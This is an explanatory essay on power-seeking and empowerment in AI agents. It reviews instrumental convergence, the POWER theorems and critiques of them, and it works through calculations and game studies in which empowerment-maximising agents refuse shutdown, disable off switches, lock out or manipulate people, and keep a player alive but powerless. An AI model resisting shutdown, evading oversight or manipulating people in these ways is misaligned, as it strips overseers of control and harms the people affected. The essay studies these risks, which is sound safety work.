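An agent can have a reason to get a key even without an empowerment reward. A robot whose only task is to deliver a parcel to an office outside the locked room will fetch the key because it has to open the door. Most warnings about power-seeking AI concern this kind of behaviour, where power is a means to some other goal.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

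An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve its final goals. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

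*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples of instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025) explains the first two in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A machine cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips if it has been shut down or destroyed. If somebody changed a paperclip-maximising machine's goal to minimising paperclips, there would be fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney adds that many items on such lists, and perhaps all of them, are forms of power.

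The thesis is that power is useful for a wide range of goals, which doesn't require any agent to enjoy or value power. Because the thesis is about usefulness, it is hard to test without defining "a wide range of goals".

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the thesis mathematical. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

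$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here the reward function $R$ gives every state a reward, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward that the best policy for $R$ collects starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so the result stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

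Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, it collects the same reward for ever. The formula reduces to that reward, so the state's POWER is the average reward, 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of a state with these two options is 2/3.

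The largest of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$, so we can score the room and the key from earlier. In the table, each place is one state and $\gamma$ is close to 1, so travelling time hardly matters.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 bits | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Closed room, 4 places | 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Room with key, 16 places | 4 bits | 16/17 = 0.94 |

Both measures rank the three situations in the same order. The key doubles the agent's empowerment but adds only 0.14 to its POWER, because an agent that can already pick the best of four rewards gains little from choosing among sixteen.

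### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

The core of the proof is a counting argument, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. In the example, the player can die to a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the best move is to walk into the ghost. If the values of death and the cherry are swapped, the best move is to go for the cherry, and if those of death and the apple are swapped instead, it is to go for the apple. Every reward function that favours death has two such variants that favour survival. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, two favour death and four favour survival.

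Turner and colleagues generalise this by comparing two actions, one of which leads to more options than the other. If the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among outcomes favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

The argument also applies to shutdown, if shutdown is treated as a terminal state. An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will settle wherever that average is highest. Shutdown is only one of the places it could settle, and most reward functions lead it somewhere else. An optimal agent therefore tends to avoid shutdown, even though no reward function in the proof explicitly rewards survival.

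"Most" here refers to a count of reshuffled reward functions, not the probability that a designer would write one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and an environment with the right symmetries. The broadest results need $\gamma$ to be 1 or very close to it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

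It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In one small world from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, but north-east is the best move for two thirds of reward functions. The northern state gives access to everything the north-eastern one does and one thing more, so going north is a detour unless the agent wants that extra thing.

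### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only what they call retargetability, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to outcome set $A$ has $n$ distinct reshuffled versions that lead to set $B$, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

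One example considers five possible first moves in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the agent picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour "down". The result is correct, but it holds because there are more of the other moves, and they aren't powerful in any ordinary sense. To get from this kind of theorem to a claim about power, you need a further reason to think that reaching the larger set of outcomes requires power.

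Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a different gap by accounting for how training shapes an agent's goals. They consider only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour.

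They then place the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and give it the option of shutting down. The rewards of the new states had no effect on training, so reshuffling them produces goals that are equally compatible with it. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for a state the agent can revisit makes staying on the better choice, because the agent can then collect the original shutdown reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are $n$ revisitable states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

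Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training in effect picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the new situation is completely separate from the training environment.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

POWER and empowerment both give high scores to states with many options, but Turner and colleagues describe worlds where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer.

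One problem with empowerment is that it is measured over a fixed horizon. For example, suppose a shuttle can drive from its depot to either of two stations and must return to the depot after each trip. If it starts at the depot, it can be at either station after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number of steps it can only be back at the depot, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Adding one step to the horizon switches the score between these values, however long the horizon is. POWER doesn't have this problem. With random rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the shuttle spends half its time at the depot, where the average reward is 1/2, and half at the better station, where the average is 2/3, so its POWER is about 7/12.

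Empowerment also doesn't account for the route an agent takes. Suppose an agent walks through one of two halls and then into one of two rooms. In one building each hall leads to a different room, while in a second building either hall leads to either room. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon in both buildings, because it can always be in either of two places. But in the second building it can choose the better hall and the better room independently. If all four places have random rewards, the best total averages about 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second. POWER reflects this difference, and Turner and colleagues note that empowerment could too if it measured information about the whole path.

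POWER also has a weakness, because someone has to choose which reward functions to average over. If they all reward only shutdown, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Empowerment needs no reward functions, but it needs a horizon and a sensor.

Both measures can credit an agent with abilities it doesn't know it has. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where POWER counts you as able to win because some policy picks the winning ticket. They propose a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an environment that has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards, an agent that acts blindly scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Under this variant, an agent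 can gain power by learning about the world.

### When influence is itself the reward

In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent knows its own reward function, goes to the state that is best under that function, and stays there, giving up its other options. Keeping options open is a pattern across many possible agents with different goals, and no individual agent in the model needs to value options. An agent with an empowerment reward does value them, so it will stop at a junction that the other agents only pass through.

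The behaviour of an empowerment-maximising agent therefore no longer depends on its other goals. Suppose an agent in the locked room has to reach one of the building's sixteen places, each equally likely to be its goal. Twelve are outside the room, so the agent has a reason to pick up the key in 75% of cases. An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to pick it up in every case. In the world with the detour, only a third of reward functions make north the best move, but an empowerment-maximising agent with a long enough horizon always goes north, because that lets it reach three final places instead of two.

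Once the robot has delivered its parcel, it no longer needs the key and has no reason to refuse to hand it back. An agent with an empowerment reward still has a reason, because it receives reward for as long as it holds the key. The contrast is weaker when a task has no natural end or the machine is unsure whether it has finished. A machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more resources, and a delivery robot in doubt may keep the key just in case.

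An agent might also come to value power for its own sake even if no designer rewards influence. Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argues that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably, that many tasks involve gaining power, and that training will reinforce the behaviour that gains it. He sees a decent chance that such a system ends up seeking power for its own sake. The writer gwern replies that this is ordinary instrumental power-seeking. In gwern's view, an agent that saves money or buys spare computing capacity without a specific plan is being prudent, like somebody who buys insurance.

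In the discussion under *Intrinsic power seeking*, a commenter paraphrases Turner's answer as saying that the agent would seek power, but not as part of any larger plan. Another commenter suggests that in practice such an agent might gather too much power even when the best strategy doesn't call for it. That could be hard to detect in a trained network. When the reward is explicitly for empowerment, it is less open to dispute that the agent seeks power for its own sake, because the designer has written that preference into the objective.

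### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideal general-purpose agent would seek power as a direct result of maximising empowerment, and not only because power helps it earn rewards. Their paper is purely theoretical.

The ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical model of general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weights each one by how well it fits the agent's history $h$, and takes the action with the highest expected reward:

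$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^*_\nu(h,a).$$

Here $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, and $Q^*_\nu(h,a)$ is the total reward the agent would get there by taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. No real computer could carry out this calculation. Self-AIXI, a version that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the exhaustive planning by predicting its own future actions with a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$. Hayashi and Takahashi work with this rule:

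$$a_t = \arg\max_a\left\{Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\right\}.$$

$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the expected total reward if the agent keeps acting as $\zeta$ predicts, $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of environments, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The term with $\lambda$ is meant to pull $\zeta$ towards $\pi^*$. Hayashi and Takahashi describe this term in their abstract as an established part of Self-AIXI, but they also explain that the original version has $\lambda = 0$, so the term is their addition. They give $\lambda$ as positive in some places and negative in another, and only a negative value would favour the actions that $\pi^*$ prefers.

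The argument then goes as follows:

1. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information between a sequence of actions $z$ and the later history $h'$:
$$\mathcal{I} = \max_p\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid h')}{p(z\mid h)}\right].$$
2. Replacing $p(z\mid h')$ with a learned approximation $q(z\mid h')$ gives the variational empowerment $\mathcal{E}$. This is the kind of lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende used.
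3. Hayashi and Takahashi equate $p(z\mid h')$ with the optimal policy's probabilities for the actions in $z$, multiplied together, and $q(z\mid h')$ with the same product for $\zeta$.
4. The difference between $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{I}$ is then a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far $\zeta$ is from $\pi^*$ and equal zero when the two agree:
$$\mathcal{E} = \max_q\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right] + \mathcal{I}.$$
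5. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximised its variational empowerment, and that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, does the same.

The last step doesn't show that the agent moves towards states with high empowerment. The term $\mathcal{I}$ doesn't depend on $\zeta$, so learning a better $\zeta$ can't change it. Suppose an agent is in the closed room, where $\mathcal{I}$ is 2 bits. If the divergence starts at 1.5 bits, the variational empowerment starts at 0.5 bits. It rises to 2 bits as the divergence falls to zero, but the agent is still in the same room without a key. The estimate now equals the true value, just as training a decoder raised the estimate for the panel of buttons and lights without changing the wiring.

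The problem is plainer if the agent earns the most reward by handing in its key and switching itself off. The optimal policy does this, $\zeta$ learns to do it too, and the divergence falls to zero as the argument requires, but the agent's empowerment drops from 4 bits to 0. The argument could show that the agent steers towards influence only if the action rule had a term that favours states with a higher $\mathcal{I}$, and it has none.

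Step 3 is also doubtful. In the definition of empowerment, $p(z\mid h')$ is the probability of the actions given what they led to, whereas a policy gives the next action based on the history so far. AIXI's optimal policy also picks a single best action except when there is a tie, so the mutual information under that policy is 0 bits, as it was for the agent that always walks to the same place. The notation is another problem, because $h'$ is a history that includes the agent's past actions. If the notation is taken literally, the actions can be read directly from $h'$, and every state with the same number of available actions would have the same empowerment.

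Hayashi and Takahashi also link the result to active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce surprise. The relevant equation has the same two terms with their signs reversed, so improving $q$ again changes only the divergence. They rely on a background claim that AIXI eventually acts optimally in any environment to which it initially gives some weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, because badly chosen initial weights can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

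Hayashi and Takahashi are right that power-seeking can have two sources. They describe an agent choosing between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little, with the same short-term reward in both. An agent that values empowerment will choose the region with more control because of its empowerment reward, which AIXI doesn't have. AIXI might choose the same region because it expects more reward there later, which would be ordinary instrumental power-seeking.

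### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophic power-seeking run together claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
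- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Most people want a salary, few would steal for money, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. So evidence that power is useful is far from enough to show that agents will seize it regardless of the consequences.

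Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that an agent would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop such an attempt, but not why an agent would make one. POWER is the ability to achieve goals in general, so it is just as useful to an agent that wants, for example, to save the whales.

Thorstad also rejects counting reshuffled reward functions as a way to judge how likely an agent is to seek power. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshuffled versions that favour crime without making crime any more likely. In the same way, training might reliably produce an agent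 that accepts shutdown, even if many reshuffled versions of its reward function would favour resisting it.

Another thought experiment replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, most reward functions would favour it by the theorems' method of counting. If agents would actually go there, designers could easily make them safe by including a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

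### Which gaps an empowerment reward closes

An empowerment reward closes most of the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The agent doesn't have to work out that influence would be useful, because it is rewarded for influence directly. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because other things matter more, but an agent rewarded only for empowerment has nothing else to weigh. If the designer adds empowerment to a task reward, the outcome depends on how the two are weighted, though even a small weight on empowerment was enough to stop the robot with the key from finishing its task.

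The objection to counting reshuffled goals no longer applies either, since the agent's goal is known. Moral understanding is also less of a safeguard, because an empowerment reward doesn't depend on whether an outcome is right or wrong. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. An empowerment-maximising agent could give the same answer and still get more reward by ignoring it.

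An agent trained with an empowerment reward may not end up seeking power for its own sake. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. The agent might instead learn something narrower, such as a habit of collecting keys.

Dreamland causes more trouble for an empowerment reward than for most goals. A Dreamland of 32 distinguishable states gives the agent 5 bits of empowerment, compared with 4 for the building and its key, even though nothing in Dreamland matters. The agent would enter it for the same reason that Belikov's agent gets stuck on a dial. This might make the agent easy to divert, but it would also make the agent useless for anything else.

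The gap between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains. The agent has reason to seek more influence as long as there are more outcomes to reach. But the logarithmic scale makes each extra bit harder to gain than the last, and with a long enough horizon there may be nothing left to gain. Whether the agent would disempower humanity depends on what it can do, how risky the attempt would be, and whether people's loss of control would raise its own score. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

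### Replies to Thorstad

Tarsney's paper is a partial reply to an earlier version of the argument, which Thorstad made in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect discounted rewards at each step. The agent instead chooses between positions, each of which gives it a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). The agent's preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected value.

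If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the additional lotteries extend the agent's options in every direction, an agent with any preferences is practically certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If one position's set of lotteries contains the other's only after the outcomes are relabelled, we can conclude only that the agent is at least as likely as not to choose the position with the larger set.

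In this framework, survival normally gives an agent more options, because a dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information never takes options away, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power fit the framework less neatly, since they would have to help with every possible goal.

Tarsney's results do apply to Goal Pursuit, because they concern what agents choose and not just what would help them. But they cover only choices that add options without removing any. Robbing a bank makes some outcomes available but rules out every outcome in which you never robbed anyone, so the results don't cover it. Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely meet this condition, since nearly all involve trade-offs.

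Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is relevant to the objection about reshuffled goals because it excludes goals that training has ruled out. But it still assumes that training picks at random from the remaining goals, and Thorstad argues that a capable agent with decent training would not end up with a random goal.

Thorstad asks for a strong case that catastrophic power-seeking is likely. Tarsney describes a more modest argument, which can justify caution without showing that disaster is probable. The argument is that because agents tend to seek power by default and their goals are difficult to check before use, nobody should be extremely confident that a new agent is free of this tendency. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

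Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. In many choices, you can't say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that would predict its behaviour, without knowing what it wants. Tarsney expects convergence to be a better guide when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Empowerment does rank every pair of states, because it gives each one a number. It therefore can't be a convergent instrumental goal in Tarsney's sense, and an agent with an empowerment reward will have a definite preference in cases where nobody could predict what an agent with unknown goals would do.

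## Why the agent's influence can conflict with people's interests

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to help or harm people only when they affect the range of outcomes it can bring about. People can do this by switching the agent off, undoing what it does, carrying out its requests or using something it needs. Each of these gives the agent a different incentive, and not all are hostile.

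### Shutdown

Salge and colleagues write that empowerment maximisation gives an agent a "natural drive for death aversion". A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong this drive can be.

Suppose an agent is in the closed room from earlier, where it has 2 bits of empowerment, and a person asks it to shut down. If it accepts, it earns a task reward of 1 and then permanently has 0 bits. If it refuses, it earns no task reward but keeps its 2 bits at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those bits add up to $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

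If the designer gives empowerment a weight of $b$, refusing is worth $20b$ and accepting is worth 1, so the agent does better by refusing whenever $b$ is above 0.05. If the agent also has the key, accepting loses it 4 bits of empowerment at every step, and the threshold falls to 0.025. The more influence an agent has, the larger the task reward must be to make it accept shutdown.

The discount factor matters just as much. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent in the closed room would lose 200 bits by shutting down, so any weight above 0.005 makes it refuse.

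Letting the agent choose when to shut down doesn't help. Waiting one step earns it $2b$ and reduces the present value of the task reward from 1 to 0.9, so the agent does better by waiting if $b$ is more than 0.05, the same threshold as before. It faces the same choice at the next step, so if it waits once, it will keep waiting.

The conflict disappears or shrinks under some conditions:

- **The shutdown is brief.** If the agent will be back on after one step, it loses only 2 bits, and it accepts as long as $b$ is below 0.5.
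- **Refusing rarely works.** If people have an even chance of forcing the agent off at each step, refusing is worth about 3.6 bits instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 0.275. The agent would then gain by making itself harder to force off.
- **The designer rewards changes in empowerment instead of its level.** As explained earlier, this kind of bonus adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, so the task reward decides.

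### People who undo what the agent does

Another small calculation illustrates the effect of interference. An agent can set a lamp to on or off. Before the agent's sensor reads the lamp, a person flips it with a probability of 0.25. The final state of the lamp is now an unreliable record of what the agent did, and the agent's empowerment is

$$1 - H(0.25) = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(0.25)$ is the entropy of an event that happens a quarter of the time. Without the person, the agent would have 1 bit. Locking the door would therefore raise its score by 0.81 bits. A faulty switch that went wrong as often would cost the agent just as much as the person does.

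The loss comes from the person's unpredictability, not from how often they touch the lamp:

| How often the person flips the lamp | Agent's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| 5% of the time | 0.71 bits |
| 25% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

Somebody who always flips the lamp doesn't reduce the agent's influence, because the agent can allow for the flip by setting the lamp the opposite way. The agent also has a full bit of influence if it can predict whether the person will flip the lamp this time. It can therefore recover its influence by keeping the person out, getting them to leave the lamp alone, training them into a routine, or watching them closely enough to predict what they will do. These methods affect the person very differently, but they receive the same empowerment score if they work equally well. In practice, locking the person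 out is likely to be more reliable than predicting their behaviour.

If the agent moves last and can reset the lamp after the person flips it, it has 1 bit again and gains nothing by locking the door. The incentive to exclude people also disappears if the agent's sensor doesn't cover the lamp, or if the person acts only after the horizon ends. But human oversight usually requires that people can reverse an agent's decisions and that the agent can't restore them.

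An off switch is also a source of interference. Suppose an agent can go to any of four places, but there is a 25% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and being switched off counts as the same outcome wherever it was heading. Its final state reveals its choice only 75% of the time, so its empowerment is 1.5 bits instead of 2. Disabling the switch beforehand would add half a bit, even if nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down.

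### Game characters that help or obstruct a player

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) tested some of these incentives in a simple video game. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, they built a computer-controlled companion that helps a player cross a dungeon. The companion chooses actions that raise a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and how much its actions can influence what the player senses. The last term keeps the companion close enough to the player to be useful.

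Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The default weights were:

| Character | Own empowerment | Player's empowerment | Influence on what the player senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Adversary | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, followed the player through a narrow corridor and tried not to block the way. It protected the player whenever its objective gave the player's empowerment a positive weight. If that weight had been zero, the player's death wouldn't have affected its score. When the player was one hit from death and an enemy also threatened the companion, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. An agent can therefore give up its own survival if its objective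 gives enough weight to someone else's options.

The first version of the companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it. It therefore treated the player as a threat and could try to stay out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with what they call trust. When the companion predicts the player's next action, it ignores any that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero.

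People who hold an off switch are in a similar position to the armed player. An agent has more reason to avoid or disarm them if it expects them to press the switch at random than if it expects them to press it only when something is wrong. A better model of people can therefore reduce the conflict. But having the agent ignore that it might be shut down, as the companion ignored that it might be shot, would work only as long as nobody needed to use the switch.

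The adversary's methods depended on what it could do. On a platform surrounded by lava, it moved close to the player and blocked the way. When it could push the player, it pushed them into the lava and stopped them from climbing out. In a level with traps, it triggered the traps from a distance as the player walked past.

When the adversary could also heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, but it healed them when they were nearly dead to keep them alive. The player was then too weak to get back to the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that a living player gave the adversary something to control, which raised its own empowerment, while the player's stayed low. When they reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

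The pushing is weak evidence about ordinary empowerment objectives, because the designers rewarded the adversary for making the player powerless. The healing is more relevant, because it came from the adversary being rewarded for its own influence. It suggests that an agent can have a reason to keep someone alive and responsive but no reason to leave them free. Both studies describe behaviour in a few small, hand-built levels and don't report how often it occurred.

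### People who carry out the agent's requests

An agent can act through people as well as bypass them. Suppose the agent can ask a person to do either of two things, and the person does the requested thing nine times out of ten and the other thing the rest of the time. This person works like the panel with two buttons and two lights, and gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment. A person who will reliably go to any of sixteen places on request gives the agent 4 bits, as much as being in the room with the key.

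The agent would lose this influence if the person left, died or stopped listening. It therefore has a reason to keep helpful people around and to make them more dependable. Raising the success rate in the first example from 90% to 100% would add 0.47 bits. Fair payment, good advice, flattery, deception and threats would all add the same amount if they worked equally well. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that maximising control can lead to manipulation or exploitation when an agent's goals don't match social values, although they offer no experiment to support this.

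Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded software agents directly for influencing each other. At each step, an agent $k$ receives its task reward plus a weighted bonus for its effect on each other agent $j$:

$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\,\right].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions given $k$'s actual action. The second averages these probabilities over the other actions $k$ could have taken. The bonus is large when $k$'s action changes what $j$ is likely to do. On average, it equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues describe it as a social form of empowerment.

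They tested it in two games with five agents, each of which earns a point for every apple it collects. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Selfish agents do badly in both games because they avoid cleaning the river in *Cleanup* and pick too many apples in *Harvest*.

The researchers tried three versions of the bonus. One rewarded influence through visible actions and another through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' behaviour and used its predictions to estimate its own influence. The table compares the group's final score with the score under an earlier method, inequity aversion, which penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's.

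| Training method | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat using the task reward alone in both games. In half of the comparisons they also beat inequity aversion, which requires agents to see each other's rewards.

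In one *Cleanup* run, an agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Other agents could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own field of view. The agent gained influence by giving them useful information.

In a simpler test, one agent was in a box that a second agent could open. With the task reward alone, the second agent collected apples and never opened the box, but with the influence bonus it opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. An agent in a box has little opportunity to react, so letting it out gave the second agent more behaviour to influence. The apples never ran out, so the freed agent didn't compete for food.

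An interest in influence can lead to cooperation, as it did here, but the design of the games helped. The agents receiving messages were trained to collect apples and could ignore any message that didn't help them. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Jaques and colleagues note that the agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would have lost its influence. They say this may not hold in one-off encounters, and that influence through actions could also be uncooperative. A person who can't check a claim, or can't safely ignore the agent, has less protection than these agents had.

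### When one agent's gain is another's loss

People affect the agent's options when they interfere with it or make requests of it. The agent also affects people's options, and whether it reduces them by increasing its own depends on how its actions and theirs combine.

Suppose a person and an agent each have a switch that flips the same lamp. The lamp can only be on or off, so its state can carry at most 1 bit of information about what they both did. If the agent uses the whole bit, none is left for the person. With separate lamps, each can have 1 bit. Similarly, a key that opens a door for everyone can increase both empowerment scores, while a key that only one can hold may force them to compete.

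Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, study this problem using a model from information theory in which two senders share one channel. If $A$ and $B$ are the two agents' actions and $R$ is the resulting state, the amounts of information they can send, $R_A$ and $R_B$, must satisfy

$$R_A \le I(A;R\mid B),\qquad R_B \le I(B;R\mid A),\qquad R_A+R_B \le I(A,B;R).$$

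The first two limits each apply to one agent, and the third applies to their total. In the shared-lamp example, all three limits are 1 bit, so the agents can split the bit in any proportion but can't each have a full bit. Capdepuy and colleagues find that usually only one agent can reach its maximum, although in some environments both can.

Two agents can have more joint influence if they coordinate. Suppose they each push a table left or right. The table moves the way they push if they agree, and in a random direction if they don't. If they choose independently, they disagree half the time and have at most 0.5 bits of joint influence. If they agree on a direction beforehand, they have 1 bit. In a numerical search of small environments, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled joint influence. An agent that needs a partner in this way has a reason to work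 with people rather than exclude them, although it may still care who picks the direction.

Other agents can also be valuable just by being present. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007), agents' empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared. Salge and colleagues describe a model from this work in which agents can sense only how crowded their surroundings are. An agent on its own has nothing to sense, and one in a dense crowd can't move. Agents that maximised their own empowerment formed complex groups that balanced having others to sense against having room to move.

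The adversary in the dungeon game competed more directly. When the platform had a single recharging tile in the middle, the adversary went to it whenever its health was nearly gone, and pushed the player off if necessary. Low health made its actions less reliable, which reduced its empowerment, so it had its own reason to take the tile. But it also gained from keeping the player weak, so the result can't be attributed to that reason alone.

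### Linked pendulums and a flock

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied agents that had no reward for helping or harming each other. Their method treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and the other agents' actions as noise. It adjusts the agents' action distributions in turn until none could gain by changing its own distribution alone. Each agent then moves in the direction that increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing.

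In the first experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, and two agents each controlled one pendulum's motor. Each agent's score measured only its influence over its own pendulum's angle. As in the single-pendulum experiments, each agent favoured the upright position because its motor had more influence there.

- When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, and the cord held the weaker pendulum back.
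- When the motors were similar and strong enough, both pendulums could reach the upright position together. Each agent generally had less empowerment than in cases where one dominated.
- When the stronger agent instead maximised the weaker one's empowerment, the weaker pendulum could get upright even with a motor that was too weak to lift it alone.

Because a cord joined the two agents, the stronger one held the weaker one back just by pursuing its own influence, without needing a hostile goal.

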